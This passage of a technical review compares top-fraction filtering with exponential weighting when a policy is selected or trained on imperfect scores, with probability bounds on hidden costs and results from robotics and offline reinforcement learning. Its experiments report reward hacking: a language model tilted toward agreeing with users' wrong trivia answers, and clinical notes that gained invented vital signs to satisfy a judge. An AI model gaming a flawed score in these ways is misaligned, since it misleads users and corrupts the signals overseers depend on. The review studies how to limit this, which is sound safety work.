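*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts and found that they ranged widely, from light to heavy. However, it rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and used "heavy" to mean that many answers score near the maximum. No bounded score is heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense, so the two findings don't conflict.

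### Experiments with faulty scores

Most recent studies of selection by faulty scores test best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring candidate. A top-10% filter applied to 75 candidates would instead choose at random among the best seven or eight. Both rules become the same as best-of-n at their strictest, when q keeps a single candidate or β grows without limit, so the failures of best-of-n are evidence against very strict selection under either rule.

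*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter language model when a reward model chose among up to 512 answers.

| Test | Peak accuracy | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted a penalty from the score where its predictions were poor. Accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers rose to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the penalty and reward combined, so the reward model was a poor guide there. This method corrects the scores rather than the selection rule, so it could precede either filtering or exponential weighting.

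True quality can change direction more than once as selection gets stricter. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem is too general in stating that quality has at most one turning point under several methods, including best-of-n, whatever the relation between score and quality. Suppose answers in the bottom half by score and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles are good, and all others are bad. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is then 59% at n = 1, 37% at n = 3, 70% at n = 20 and 1% at n = 500. A designer should therefore test a range of settings instead of stopping at the first decline.

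Hsu and colleagues compared selection rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference tasks. As the number of candidates rose to 1,024, true quality typically began to fall under both the hard maximum and exponential weights. Linear weights, which are proportional to the reward, avoided the decline but stopped improving early. A rule that moved between exponential and linear weights according to each prompt's estimated tail did better than either fixed choice. The comparison didn't include a top-fraction filter.

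The most direct test of softening a hard maximum is from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot propose 75 short action sequences at a time. A physics simulator predicted each sequence's outcome and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to the predictions, then compared always choosing the top-scoring sequence with choosing one at random in proportion to exponential weights. Each result in the table covers 600 episodes. The β shown is a favourable one for that error, in units of the typical spread of scores.

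| Error in the predictions | Safe completion, hard maximum | Safe completion, exponential weights | Episodes with violations, maximum to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% (β = 2) | 9.8% to 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% (β = 16) | 7.8% to 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% (β = 8) | 9.5% to 7.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely, so even the hard maximum helped slightly overall. But the hard maximum did much worse on some tasks. When the robot had to hand over a soda can and object positions were noisy, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 75 cut the safe completion rate from 50% to 10%.

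The gains from softening are modest. The two larger ones are a little over four percentage points, with a standard error of about three points if the episodes are independent. No single β was best throughout. With error-free predictions, a hard maximum completed 49.8% of episodes safely, which is lower than two of the softened results. Softening may therefore do more than reduce the effect of prediction errors. For example, it may also partly make up for scoring only five steps ahead.

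Softening also can't remove errors that make a dangerous action look safe. When object positions were noisy, Khattar and colleagues considered only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe and took the one with the best progress score. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A top-fraction filter that used the same predictions would be exposed to these errors too, but the study didn't test one. In the experiments described earlier, Carey tested a top-fraction filter on deliberately flawed scores.

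## What each rule guarantees about unmeasured costs

If we keep only the top fraction q of demonstrations, the average of any unmeasured cost is at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution μ. Exponential weighting also has guarantees, but they require either a limit on the scores or some knowledge of how large the rare costs can be.

### What each bound requires

Let w be the ratio of a behaviour's probability under a policy π to its probability under μ. The average cost under π is then E_μ[wc], the average under μ of each behaviour's cost c times its ratio w. The bounds below limit this average using different facts about the ratios.

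| What limits the policy | Upper bound on its average cost | What the designer must know about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter keeping the top fraction q | E_μ[c] / q | Its average |
| Exponential weighting, scores within a range of width D | exp(βD) × E_μ[c] | Its average |
| A χ² divergence of χ² | E_μ[c] + √(χ² × variance of c) | Its average and variance |
| A KL divergence of K | (K + log E_μ[exp(tc)]) / t, for any t > 0 | The average of exp(tc) |

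The first row is Taylor's guarantee, and the second applies the same reasoning to exponential weighting. Kang's limits on the ratio imply that if the scores span a range of width D, no ratio exceeds exp(βD). This limit can be very loose. If normal scores are cut off at −3 and 3, exponential weighting with β = 2.146 has a largest ratio of about 78, but exp(βD) is about 390,000. The gap arises because the formula also covers the case where almost all behaviour has the lowest score. With data, a designer can get a better figure by dividing the largest weight by the average weight.

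Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, call the tilt's largest ratio its coverage coefficient. They use it to measure how hard the tilt is to learn, not how dangerous it is, because it is roughly the number of answers a language model must generate to get a high-scoring one by chance. They prove that learning the tilt by sampling takes at least about that many samples, or exp(βD) if that is smaller.

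The χ² bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because χ² is the variance of w. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a similar bound for errors in a learned reward, in which the average error under the new policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the base policy.

The KL bound follows from the proof that the exponential tilt is optimal. Replacing the score with the cost c and β with t in that proof shows that a policy with KL divergence K from μ has an average cost of at most K/t + (1/t) log E_μ[exp(tc)]. If the cost lies between 0 and some maximum, a simpler bound, which Aminian and colleagues use for rewards, also holds. The average cost can rise by at most the maximum times √(K/2). A top-10% filter has a KL divergence of 2.303 nats, so this simpler bound is 1.07 times the maximum, which is uninformative because the average can never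 rise by more than the maximum.

The last column of the table matters because nobody has measured the cost. A cost of 0.001 on every attempt and a cost of 1,000 on one attempt in a million both average 0.001, and a top-10% filter keeps either average to at most 0.01. No policy can change the average of the constant cost. But a policy with a χ² divergence of 9, the same as the filter's, could raise the average of the rare cost to about 3, and a policy with a KL divergence of 2.303 nats could raise it to about 200. A thousand demonstrations would probably contain no instance of the rare cost, so the designer couldn't tell from them which case applied.

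If the cost is heavy-tailed under μ, the average of exp(tc) is infinite for every positive t, so the KL bound gives no finite limit. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in learning theory, where information measures based on KL can stay small while rare extreme events dominate the result. The χ² bound still applies if the cost has finite variance, and the filter's bound requires only a finite average.

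### A one-in-a-million catastrophe

Suppose the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the catastrophe has probability one in a million under μ. A top-10% filter can raise that probability to at most one in 100,000.

To find the most that a KL limit allows, let p be the base probability and y the new one. The policy that reaches y with the least KL divergence scales everything else down in proportion, so the highest possible y satisfies

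y log(y/p) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − p)) = K.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that this equation has only one solution above p, provided K is less than log(1/p). When p is one in a million and K is 2.303, the solution is y = 0.203. The first term is 0.203 × 12.22, or about 2.48, and the second is about −0.18. A KL limit of 2.303 nats therefore allows a catastrophe about 20% of the time.

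A policy produced by exponential weighting need not be nearly that bad. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution and the catastrophe occupies the top millionth, it occurs at scores above 4.75. Exponential weighting with the same KL divergence shifts the distribution up by 2.146. The catastrophe then starts 2.61 standard deviations above the new average, so its probability is about 0.46%.

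| Rule or limit | Highest probability, base one in a million | Highest probability, base one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10% filter | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| Any policy with χ² of at most 9 | 0.30% | 0.0095% |
| Any policy with KL of at most 2.303 nats | 20% | 13% |
| Exponential weighting, normal scores, KL of 2.303 nats | 0.46% | 0.006% |

The filter has a χ² divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.303 nats, so it exactly meets all three limits, but the limits give very different protection. Making the catastrophe a thousand times rarer cuts its maximum probability under the filter a thousandfold, but lowers the maximum under the KL limit only from 20% to 13%. Kwa and colleagues approximate the KL divergence needed to raise a rare output's probability from p to y as y log(y/p), which grows only logarithmically as the output becomes rarer.

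### The worst policy and the tilt itself

The 20% figure describes the worst policy that a KL limit permits. That policy also weights exponentially, but by cost instead of score. Exponential weighting by score would match it only if the catastrophe scored far above everything else and everything else scored nearly the same. At β = 2.146, the gap would have to be 5.8 points.

Kwa and colleagues likewise note that the policies in their heavy-tail result are not the only optimal ones, so it would be unfair to treat 20% as a prediction for exponential weighting. But a KL divergence reported without the score distribution is not enough to rule that figure out.

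Even when scores are normally distributed, the risk depends heavily on where the catastrophic behaviour falls in that distribution. The next table shows the new probability, in chances per million, of a catastrophe whose original probability was one in a million.

| Where the catastrophic behaviour lies | Top-10% filter | Exponential weighting, same KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all scores | 1 | 1 |
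| Spread evenly over the top 10% | 10 | 8 |
| Spread evenly over the top 1% | 10 | 43 |
| Spread evenly over the top 0.1% | 10 | 170 |
| The top millionth | 10 | 4,600 |

If the harm is mostly unrelated to the score, both rules are about as safe as the demonstrators. Exponential weighting is much riskier than the filter when the harm occurs mainly at extreme scores, for example because the best way to score highly is to exploit a flaw in the scoring. To match the filter's harm rate of 10 in a million in the last row, β would have to fall to about 0.49. That would lower the average score to 0.49, compared with the filter's 1.755.

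A concentrated harm is at least easier to find in trial runs. If each run has a 0.46% chance of catastrophe, 500 runs would include one about 90% of the time. At the filter's rate of one in 100,000, they would include one about 0.5% of the time. Easier detection helps only if the trial runs are safe and someone recognises the harm.

### Capping the weights

Someone who prefers exponential weighting can reply that capping the weights fixes the problem. Suppose the designer keeps the KL penalty and adds Taylor's limit of 1/q on every ratio. In terms of w, the policy should maximise

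E_μ[wr − (1/β) w log w], with E_μ[w] = 1 and w ≤ 1/q.

Each behaviour contributes to this total through its own w, and the only link between behaviours is that the ratios must average 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a price on that shared budget. Without the cap, the best w for a score r satisfies

r − (1/β)(log w + 1) = λ,

which gives w = C exp(βr), where C is the same for every behaviour. If this value exceeds 1/q, the best permitted choice is 1/q itself, because each contribution rises steadily until w reaches its uncapped optimum. The solution is therefore

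w = min(1/q, C exp(βr)),

with C set so that the ratios average 1.

Removing the cap gives ordinary exponential weighting. If β grows without limit while q stays fixed, the weights below the cap shrink to zero and the rule becomes a top-fraction filter. With the cap in place, the average cost is at most E_μ[c]/q at every β, which is the same guarantee the filter gives.

For the five demonstrations with scores 1 to 5, a cap of 2.5 and β = 1 give shares of about 0.50, 0.32, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02, from best to worst. The average score is 4.25 and the KL divergence is 0.44 nats. The KL-penalised objective is 3.80, compared with 3.84 for ordinary exponential weighting and 3.58 for the filter with the same largest ratio.

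The next table shows what a ratio limit of 10 costs when scores are normal.

| β | Average score with the cap | KL (nats) | Average score without a cap, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.146 | 1.50 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.87 |
| No limit (top-10% filter) | 1.755 | 2.303 | 2.146 |

In the first row, the cap lowers the average score by 0.07 points and cuts the highest probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe from about 740 in a million to 10 in a million. This is a strong reply to the case for a hard cutoff, because Taylor's argument supports a limit on the ratio, and a designer who also cares about KL divergence can stay within that limit without weighting everything above a cutoff equally.

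Existing methods cap the raw weight exp(βr) rather than the ratio. The largest ratio is then the cap divided by the average weight. With normal scores, β = 2.146 and a cap of 20, the average weight is about 3.9, so the largest ratio is about 5.1. The weighted average score is 1.25. A filter with the same largest ratio reaches an average score of 1.41, but its KL divergence is 1.64 nats, compared with 0.91 for the capped weights.

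A cap on raw weights doesn't guarantee a ratio below the cap. If one action in a hundred has an advantage of 99 and the rest have an advantage of −1, the same β and cap give an average weight of only 0.32, and the rare action becomes about 63 times as likely. A designer who wants Taylor's guarantee should cap the weights after dividing them by their average, then adjust C until the ratios average 1 again.

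### A guarantee based on correlation

Taylor's guarantee covers a score that leaves out a cost. A score can also be too high for some behaviour and too low for other behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the score correlates with true performance under the base behaviour. In their traffic simulation, the score is the average speed of vehicles and the true aim is to cut total commuting time. Higher average speed goes with lower total commuting time when people drive normally, but this can stop being true when a system optimises speed.

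Measure the score and true performance in units of their own standard deviations under μ, and let ρ be their correlation. The guarantee is then

gain in true performance ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

The score is the sum of ρ times true performance and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ², so the χ² bound limits how much of the gain in score can come from the remainder. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the result as a penalty on departure from the base policy. The penalty's strength is the score's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so it grows as the correlation weakens.

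With normally distributed scores, keeping the top 10% of demonstrations raises the mean score by 1.755 standard deviations and has a χ² divergence of 9, so it is guaranteed to improve true performance if the correlation ρ between score and true performance is above 0.81. Exponential weighting with the same KL divergence has a χ² divergence of 99 and is only guaranteed to improve true performance if ρ is above 0.98. If it instead has the same effective sample size as the filter, the guarantee requires ρ above 0.86.

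Exponential weighting does better when selection is mild. For this guarantee, a top-half filter needs a correlation above 0.60, while exponential weighting with the same effective sample size needs one above 0.55. At a given effective sample size, whichever rule has the higher average score has the better guarantee.

### The regret bound

The most informative guarantee for exponential weighting is the bound mentioned earlier on the loss from inaccurate scores, which Dandapanthula and colleagues proved in October 2026. It measures that loss against the best policy available, not against the demonstrators. Let h be the true score and r the score used for weighting, and let π_h and π_r be the corresponding tilts of μ. J is the average true score minus the KL penalty. The loss, called the regret, satisfies

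J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (β/2) × M × Var_ν(h − r).

Here ν is the distribution of behaviour on which someone measures the score's errors, and Var_ν is the variance under ν. The coverage factor M is the largest ratio of the tilted μ's probability to ν's as the score used for tilting changes gradually from r to h.

The proof starts from the identity that regret equals (1/β) × KL(π_r‖π_h). As the score changes from r to h, the second derivative of the log normaliser is β² times the variance of the error under the current tilt. The KL divergence is a weighted integral of this second derivative along the path, and the weights integrate to ½, which gives the factor of ½ in the bound. Each variance along the path is at most M times the variance under ν.

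If the only error is an unmeasured cost, then h = r − c and the variance in the bound is the variance of c. Suppose the best of the five demonstrations has a hidden cost of 2, so its true score is 3. With β = 1 and errors measured under μ, M is about 3.18 and the variance is 0.64, so the bound is 1.02, while the actual regret is 0.47. In this example, the top-40% filter has a higher average true score than exponential weighting, 3.5 versus 3.18, because it puts less weight on the flawed demonstration.

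When ν is μ, the bound for exponential weighting requires knowing both a largest ratio and a variance, which is more than the filter's bound requires. With unbounded normal scores, M can be infinite. The designer can lower M by choosing a different ν and measuring the score's errors on the behaviour that exponential weighting is likely to favour.

Dandapanthula and colleagues call their version of this envelope sampling. They consider a set of plausible true scores near the one in use, each with a corresponding tilt. For each output, they find the highest probability that any of these tilts gives it, and they draw outputs for expert checking in proportion to those probabilities. They prove that this minimizes the worst-case M.

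In one test, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the automatic judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's. Exponential weighting with β = 4 raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The researchers calculated the effect of the weighting exactly, so the rise wasn't due to imperfect training. Keeping the top-scoring half of the answers to each question could at most have doubled the error rate, to 6.2%.

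They then corrected the judge's scores on 256 sampled answers. When the answers came from the original model, the error rate after weighting stayed above 33%, because the samples rarely included the wrong answers that the judge overrated. With envelope samples, the rate fell to 2.1%. Collecting every relevant label took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

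A second test used notes written from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, and about 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After the researchers revised the judge using eight labelled notes from the original model and trained against it, the share rose to 19.8%. When they used eight envelope samples instead, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model, not a physician, provided the labels.

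These results show that exponential weighting can be much safer when someone checks the behaviour it favours, but they depend on the person or model checking to recognise the harm. The filter's bound, by contrast, covers costs nobody has thought to look for. The theory behind envelope sampling also assumes that the true score is close to the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge a designer usually can't verify.

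### From the ideal distribution to a trained network

As Carey notes for the filter, these bounds apply to the reweighted distribution, not to the network trained to imitate it.

A small fitting error can make the network much riskier than the filter's guarantee allows. If the total variation distance between the network and the ideal filter is 0.001, the network could cause the catastrophe about once in a thousand attempts, even if the ideal filter causes it at most once in 100,000. To keep the extra risk below one in 100,000 using Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the network would have to be at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. No ordinary test of a trained network could confirm a fit that close. Plain imitation and exponential weighting have the same problem.

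The dataset is also only a sample of μ. A set of 1,000 demonstrations has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the one-in-a-million catastrophe. If it does, and that demonstration ranks in the top 10%, the filter gives it 1% of the weight. The guarantee of one in 100,000 holds only on average over the datasets the designer might have collected. Most of those datasets don't contain the catastrophe, and its probability under the trained network then depends on how the network generalises.

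### Selection across a whole dataset

A filter that ranks the whole dataset limits how much more common each combination of situation and action can become, but not how much more likely an action can become within one situation. Suppose robots start equally often from an easy position and a hard one, and a top-10% filter keeps 19.9% of the records from the easy position and 0.1% of those from the hard one. An action that is kept in the hard position can then become up to 1,000 times as likely there.

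The filter removes most records of the hard position, but the robot can still start there. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance there could therefore rise to one in a thousand. Ranking within each situation restores the limit of 1/q. A threshold filter has the same weakness, since the fraction it keeps can be tiny in some situations.

If the network can fit every prompt, the ratio within each prompt depends only on that prompt's scores, so Kang's limits hold separately for each prompt. When scores fall in a narrow range, exponential weighting can therefore have a better guarantee than a filter that ranks the whole dataset.

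### Repeated decisions

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the ratios can multiply. A top-10% filter applied to six independent decisions can make a particular sequence a million times as likely, so a one-in-a-million sequence can become certain.

Taylor illustrates this with two identical games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that many points, and the base distribution is uniform. Keeping the top eighth in each game separately leaves pairs in which both numbers are above 0.875, and each such pair is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Keeping the top eighth of pairs by total score leaves pairs that add up to at least 1.5, each only 8 times as likely as under the base distribution.

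The separate filters average 1.875 points in total, and the joint filter averages 1.667. The extra points come from the separate filters' larger ratio of 64. A joint filter allowed the same ratio would average 1.882.

Exponential weighting gives the same result whether the games are separate or joined. Because exp(β(r₁ + r₂)) equals exp(βr₁) × exp(βr₂), the ratio for a pair is still the product of the ratios for its two games. To limit the largest ratio for pairs to 8, β must be about 2.6, which gives an average total of 1.39.

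Carey ranks whole recordings, which corresponds to the joint filter. But a network that clones the recordings step by step can combine parts of different recordings, so it may produce sequences that no demonstrator would have produced.

Filtering each game separately is safe enough if the cost is a separate amount for each game, because each game's average cost, and therefore the total, rises by a factor of at most 8. It can be dangerous if the cost depends on the combination of games. Taylor imagines a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute, with each choice equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs them as a program. No single trade can become more than twice as likely as before, but a sequence of trades could form a harmful program.

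When costs add up over time, a designer can limit how many times more often the new policy reaches each situation and takes each action there than the demonstrators did. The new policy's average cost is then at most that limit times the demonstrators' average cost. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for measuring departure from the demonstrators this way because comparing actions alone can miss where they lead. For example, one unusual turn of the wheel is a small change in a long drive, but it can put the car on a road that no demonstrator used.

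They tested these penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model. Penalties based on both situations and actions gave better true performance than penalties on actions alone in all the environments, and χ² penalties often did better than KL penalties. They applied the penalties during reinforcement learning, so the results bear more directly on which distance measure to use than on whether to filter or weight. Kwa and colleagues add that the weakness they found in KL divergence remains even when the divergence is based on how often a policy reaches each situation.

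## Experiments that compare filtering with weighting

When researchers train policies with each rule on the same data, neither rule consistently performs better. Exponential weighting has done much better where a filter left too little data or removed steps that a longer task depended on. Filters have done better on several simpler tasks and on one set of near-expert demonstrations. Most of these experiments filtered at a threshold of zero advantage, so the fraction kept varied with the data and the critic.

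### Easy and hard control tasks

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared filtering with exponential weighting in critic-regularized regression (CRR), their method for learning from fixed recordings. One filter kept a recorded action if the critic rated it above the average of several actions sampled from the policy being trained. A stricter filter kept the action only if the critic rated it above all of those samples. The exponential version capped its weights at 20. The table shows scores on eight of the 16 simulated tasks in the paper's two main sets.

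| Task | Plain imitation | Filter | Stricter filter | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 386 | 860 | 858 | 664 |
| Walker, standing | 386 | 881 | 929 | 797 |
| Cheetah, running | 407 | 453 | 415 | 577 |
| Inserting a ball | 385 | 654 | 636 | 625 |
| Rodent, timed taps | 325 | 615 | 588 | 543 |
| Humanoid, running | 382 | 412 | 226 | 586 |
| Humanoid, corridor | 220 | 484 | 245 | 918 |
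| Rodent, jumping gaps | 463 | 492 | 392 | 957 |

The ordinary filter scored higher than exponential weighting on nine of the 16 tasks and lower on seven. Its lead was under 100 points on each of those nine except cartpole, while exponential weighting led by about 400 points or more on three tasks. The two performed similarly on four further tasks with a simulated robot arm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a simple task needs only a few good actions, so exponential weighting does worse because it also copies mediocre ones. On harder tasks, the filter may discard too much. In the humanoid running task, it kept only 10–12% of the recorded actions, an average probability ratio of about 8 to 10. The stricter filter kept 2–5%, a ratio of about 20 to 50, and scored well below plain imitation, which copies every recorded action.

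Difficulty doesn't explain every result. Wang and colleagues class cheetah running as easy, yet exponential weighting scored higher there, and the filter was slightly ahead on the harder task of inserting a ball. The scores also don't isolate the effect of the training rule, because at run time every version, including those trained with a filter, sampled several actions from its policy and chose among them with exponential weights based on the critic's estimates.

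### The cost of tuning

Grigsby and Qi switched to a filter because they couldn't find a good default for exponential weighting. They had tested three ways of controlling the scale of the advantages, each with three values of β, on three simulated robots. The rankings of these nine versions on the walker and the hopper were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of about 0.02).

However, one version, which clipped the advantages and set β = 3, did well on all three robots. It scored 4,446 on the walker, 3,326 on the hopper and 10,280 on the cheetah, each more than 91% of the best score among the nine versions. Nobody could have picked that version without seeing the results, and there were only three tasks, but the scores suggest that much of the trouble came from how the other versions scaled the advantages. The comparison did not include filtering, so it is evidence about tuning effort,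 not about whether filtering or weighting produces better policies.

A more recent method controls the scale by design. Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, start with a robot policy that turns random noise into a short sequence of actions. They freeze that policy and train a small network to adjust the noise, so that the actions come closer to the better demonstrated ones. In each training batch, they rescale the advantages to lie between 0 and 1:

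normalised advantage = (A − lowest A in batch) / (highest A in batch − lowest A in batch).

Each weight is the exponential of β times this number. With β = 3, the weights lie between 1 and about 20, whatever units the reward uses.

This range also limits how few demonstrations can dominate a batch. If all weights lie between 1 and R, the effective sample size is smallest when every weight is at one of the two extremes. With a fraction p of the batch at R and the rest at 1, the effective fraction is

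(1 + p(R − 1))² / (1 + p(R² − 1)).

The effective fraction is lowest at p = 1/(R + 1), where it equals 4R/(1 + R)². For β = 3, R is about 20.1 and the minimum is 18%, or about 46 of the 256 samples in a batch. This lower bound holds however wrong the critic is, but it weakens quickly as β rises and is useless at β = 10.

Rescaling handles a single wrong score much better than raw exponential weighting does. If a batch has one faulty advantage of 8 and the other 255 are roughly normal and lie between −3 and 3, rescaling gives the faulty record about 3% of the weight. The error still stretches the scale, which roughly halves the strength of selection among the other records.

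Tang and colleagues tested four values of β on four simulated tasks in which a robot hand operates objects such as a laptop and a tap.

| β | Success with rescaled advantages | Success with raw advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 59.5% | About 46.5% |
| 3 | About 61.5% | About 48.5% |
| 5 | About 60.5% | About 45% |
| 10 | About 58.5% | About 37% |

Rescaling the advantages mattered far more than the choice of β. Tang and colleagues attribute the poor results with raw advantages to weights that concentrate on too few samples. That is plausible at β = 10 but less so at β = 1. The only reward in these tasks is a single 1 for success, so true advantages lie between −1 and 1. With accurate estimates, the largest weight at β = 1 would be at most about seven times the smallest. Either the critic's estimates were far outside the possible range or something else also hurt the results.

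### Soft weights against the top half

*AWLS* also directly tests a top-fraction filter, which ranks the demonstrations by average advantage, keeps the top 50% and weights those equally. All versions in the next table adjust the same frozen policy on the same four tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task.

| Training weights | Average success |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for everything | 55.9% |
| Exponential weights, advantages shuffled at random | 55.3% |
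| Top 50% of demonstrations | 60.2% |
| Exponential weights, β = 3 | 62.2% |

Shuffling the advantages removed the whole gain, so the improvement came from the critic's estimates and not from uneven weighting itself. Filtering and weighting both used these estimates. Tang and colleagues say soft weights did better because they keep all the demonstrations and depend less on an imperfect ranking.

The two-point gap is too small to show which method is better. Each figure comes from 240 test episodes, so the difference has a standard error of about four points if the episodes are independent. The filter's 60.2% is also within the range of scores that exponential weighting produced as β varied. Setting β = 1 is close to weighting equally, yet it scored about 3.6 points higher than equal weighting did in its separate run. Differences of a few points may therefore reflect variation between runs.

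The two methods in this test also differ in how strongly they select. If the advantages in a batch of 256 are roughly normal, their range is about 5.6 standard deviations, so β = 3 on the rescaled advantages is like β = 0.53 on advantages measured in standard deviations. That gives an effective sample of about 75% of the data and a KL divergence of 0.14 nats, compared with 50% and 0.69 nats for the filter. The exponential weights may have done slightly better because they selected more gently, and a filter that kept 75% of the demonstrations might have matched them.

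The filter accepted or rejected whole demonstrations, while the exponential weights applied to individual actions. If a demonstration had a clumsy start and an excellent finish, the filter had to keep or discard all of it.

The demonstrations in this test were also clean, so a filter had little to remove. In a separate dataset, half the actions came from an expert and half from the same expert with added noise. The critic rated a random clean action above a random noisy one 88% of the time. Exponential weights with β = 3 gave clean actions about 2.25 times the weight of noisy ones, or roughly 69% of the total. If the ratings within each group are normally distributed, keeping the top-rated half of the actions would have raised the clean share to about 80%. Tang and colleagues didn't test the filter on this mixture, where it would have had more to remove.

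### Demonstrations and play data

The results favour filtering more clearly in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, which compares many ways of training a policy from the same critic. The filter keeps every action with a positive advantage. The exponential version caps the weights at 100 and tunes the temperature for each task or group of tasks. Both methods train the same kind of generative policy, with ten runs per task.

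The simulated tasks come with two kinds of data. The demonstration data comes from near-expert policies attempting the task and includes a few failures. The play data comes from scripted behaviour that pursues random goals, so most of it is poor for any given task.

| Data and task group | Filter | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations: one block | 75.1% | 61.6% |
| Demonstrations: two blocks | 55.4% | 35.4% |
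| Demonstrations: chamber | 48.7% | 39.5% |
| Play: one cube | 75.7% | 87.9% |
| Play: two cubes | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Play: scene | 89.9% | 84.7% |
| Play: 3×3 puzzle | 1.5% | 2.3% |

On the demonstration data, the filter had a higher average than weighting on each of the six tasks, with a mean success rate of 55.3% against 41.9%. On the play data, each rule did clearly better on one group, and both failed almost completely on the other two groups.

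Better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The search covered three temperatures for the demonstration tasks and four for the play tasks. The chosen temperature was at the edge of the range for three of the six demonstration tasks and for all four play groups, so the best value may have been outside that range. The exponential version also used raw advantages, which did badly in *AWLS*.

The filter had no setting to tune, but it was probably stricter on the play data than on the demonstrations because the critic was trained differently. The critic compared each action's value with a baseline for the situation, and the filter kept actions that scored above zero, meaning above the baseline. For the demonstration tasks, the baseline was an ordinary average, so the filter would keep roughly half the actions. For the play tasks, the baseline weighted values above it nine times as heavily as values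 below it, so only about 19% of actions would exceed it if the values were normally distributed and the critic was accurate.

Two other methods in the study suggest that training matters as much as the choice of target. The first combines a policy trained on all actions with one trained only on positive-advantage actions, and exaggerates the difference between them when generating an action. This should change nothing if the filter is exact, because the ratio of the filtered policy's probability to the full policy's is the same for every kept action and zero for every other action. But it raised success with two blocks from 55.4% to 76.5%, probably because the trained filtered policy still gave some probability to actions it should have excluded.

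The study's own method, Advantage Guidance, aims for the exponential tilt without weighting the demonstrations. It trains a policy that takes the desired advantage as an input, then steers each action by the difference between the policy's outputs for a high and a low desired advantage. This reached 95.9%, 91.4% and 73.3% on the three demonstration groups, far above both simple rules. The poor results of exponential weights there are therefore weak evidence against the tilt as a target. But Advantage Guidance also trains on extra actions that it generates and scores with the critic, so the target alone can't explain its lead.

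### When the discarded steps connect the rest

*SPAR* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering and weighting separately and together. SPAR trains a small correction to a cloned policy. It scores each action by how much better the critics rate it than the cloned policy's choice, divided by how much the critics disagree. The filter drops every action with a score of zero or less. The table uses the temperature at which exponential weights did best on the pen and maze tasks, which is equivalent to a β of about 3.3.

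| Training weights | Hopper | Cheetah | Turning a pen | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for everything | 99.0 | 87.8 | 56.4 | 45.0 |
| Filter only | 98.6 | 93.3 | 64.8 | 32.5 |
| Exponential weights only | 94.9 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 71.0 |
| Filter, then exponential weights | 97.1 | 97.0 | 65.4 | 30.0 |

Filtering fails most clearly in the maze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. There may be no recording of the whole route, so the policy has to join pieces of different recordings, and some of the joining steps have low estimated advantages. Zhao and colleagues argue that the filter discards these steps when the estimates fluctuate around zero. Exponential weighting scored 48.3, 71.0 and 65.0 at the three temperatures they tried. The filter scored 32.5, which was also worse than equal weighting.

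On the pen task, whether exponential weights beat the plain filter depended on the temperature β. The weights scored 76.2 at β = 3.3 but only about 56 or 57 at β = 1 and β = 10, while the filter scored 64.8. Averaged over the three tasks other than the maze, the filter scored 85.6, about the same as exponential weights at β = 3.3 (86.5) and better than at β = 1 (82.1) or β = 10 (78.8).

Combining the rules worked best on the cheetah, where the data came from a mix of average and expert policies and plenty of good actions remained after filtering. These results come from only three training runs per setting, and SPAR's best published scores on these four tasks are the best entries in this comparison. Choosing the best of eight settings by the same scores used to measure its lead tends to exaggerate that lead. The 38-point gap on the maze is too large to be explained this way, but differences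 of a few points on the other tasks may not be.

### Scores close to the cutoff

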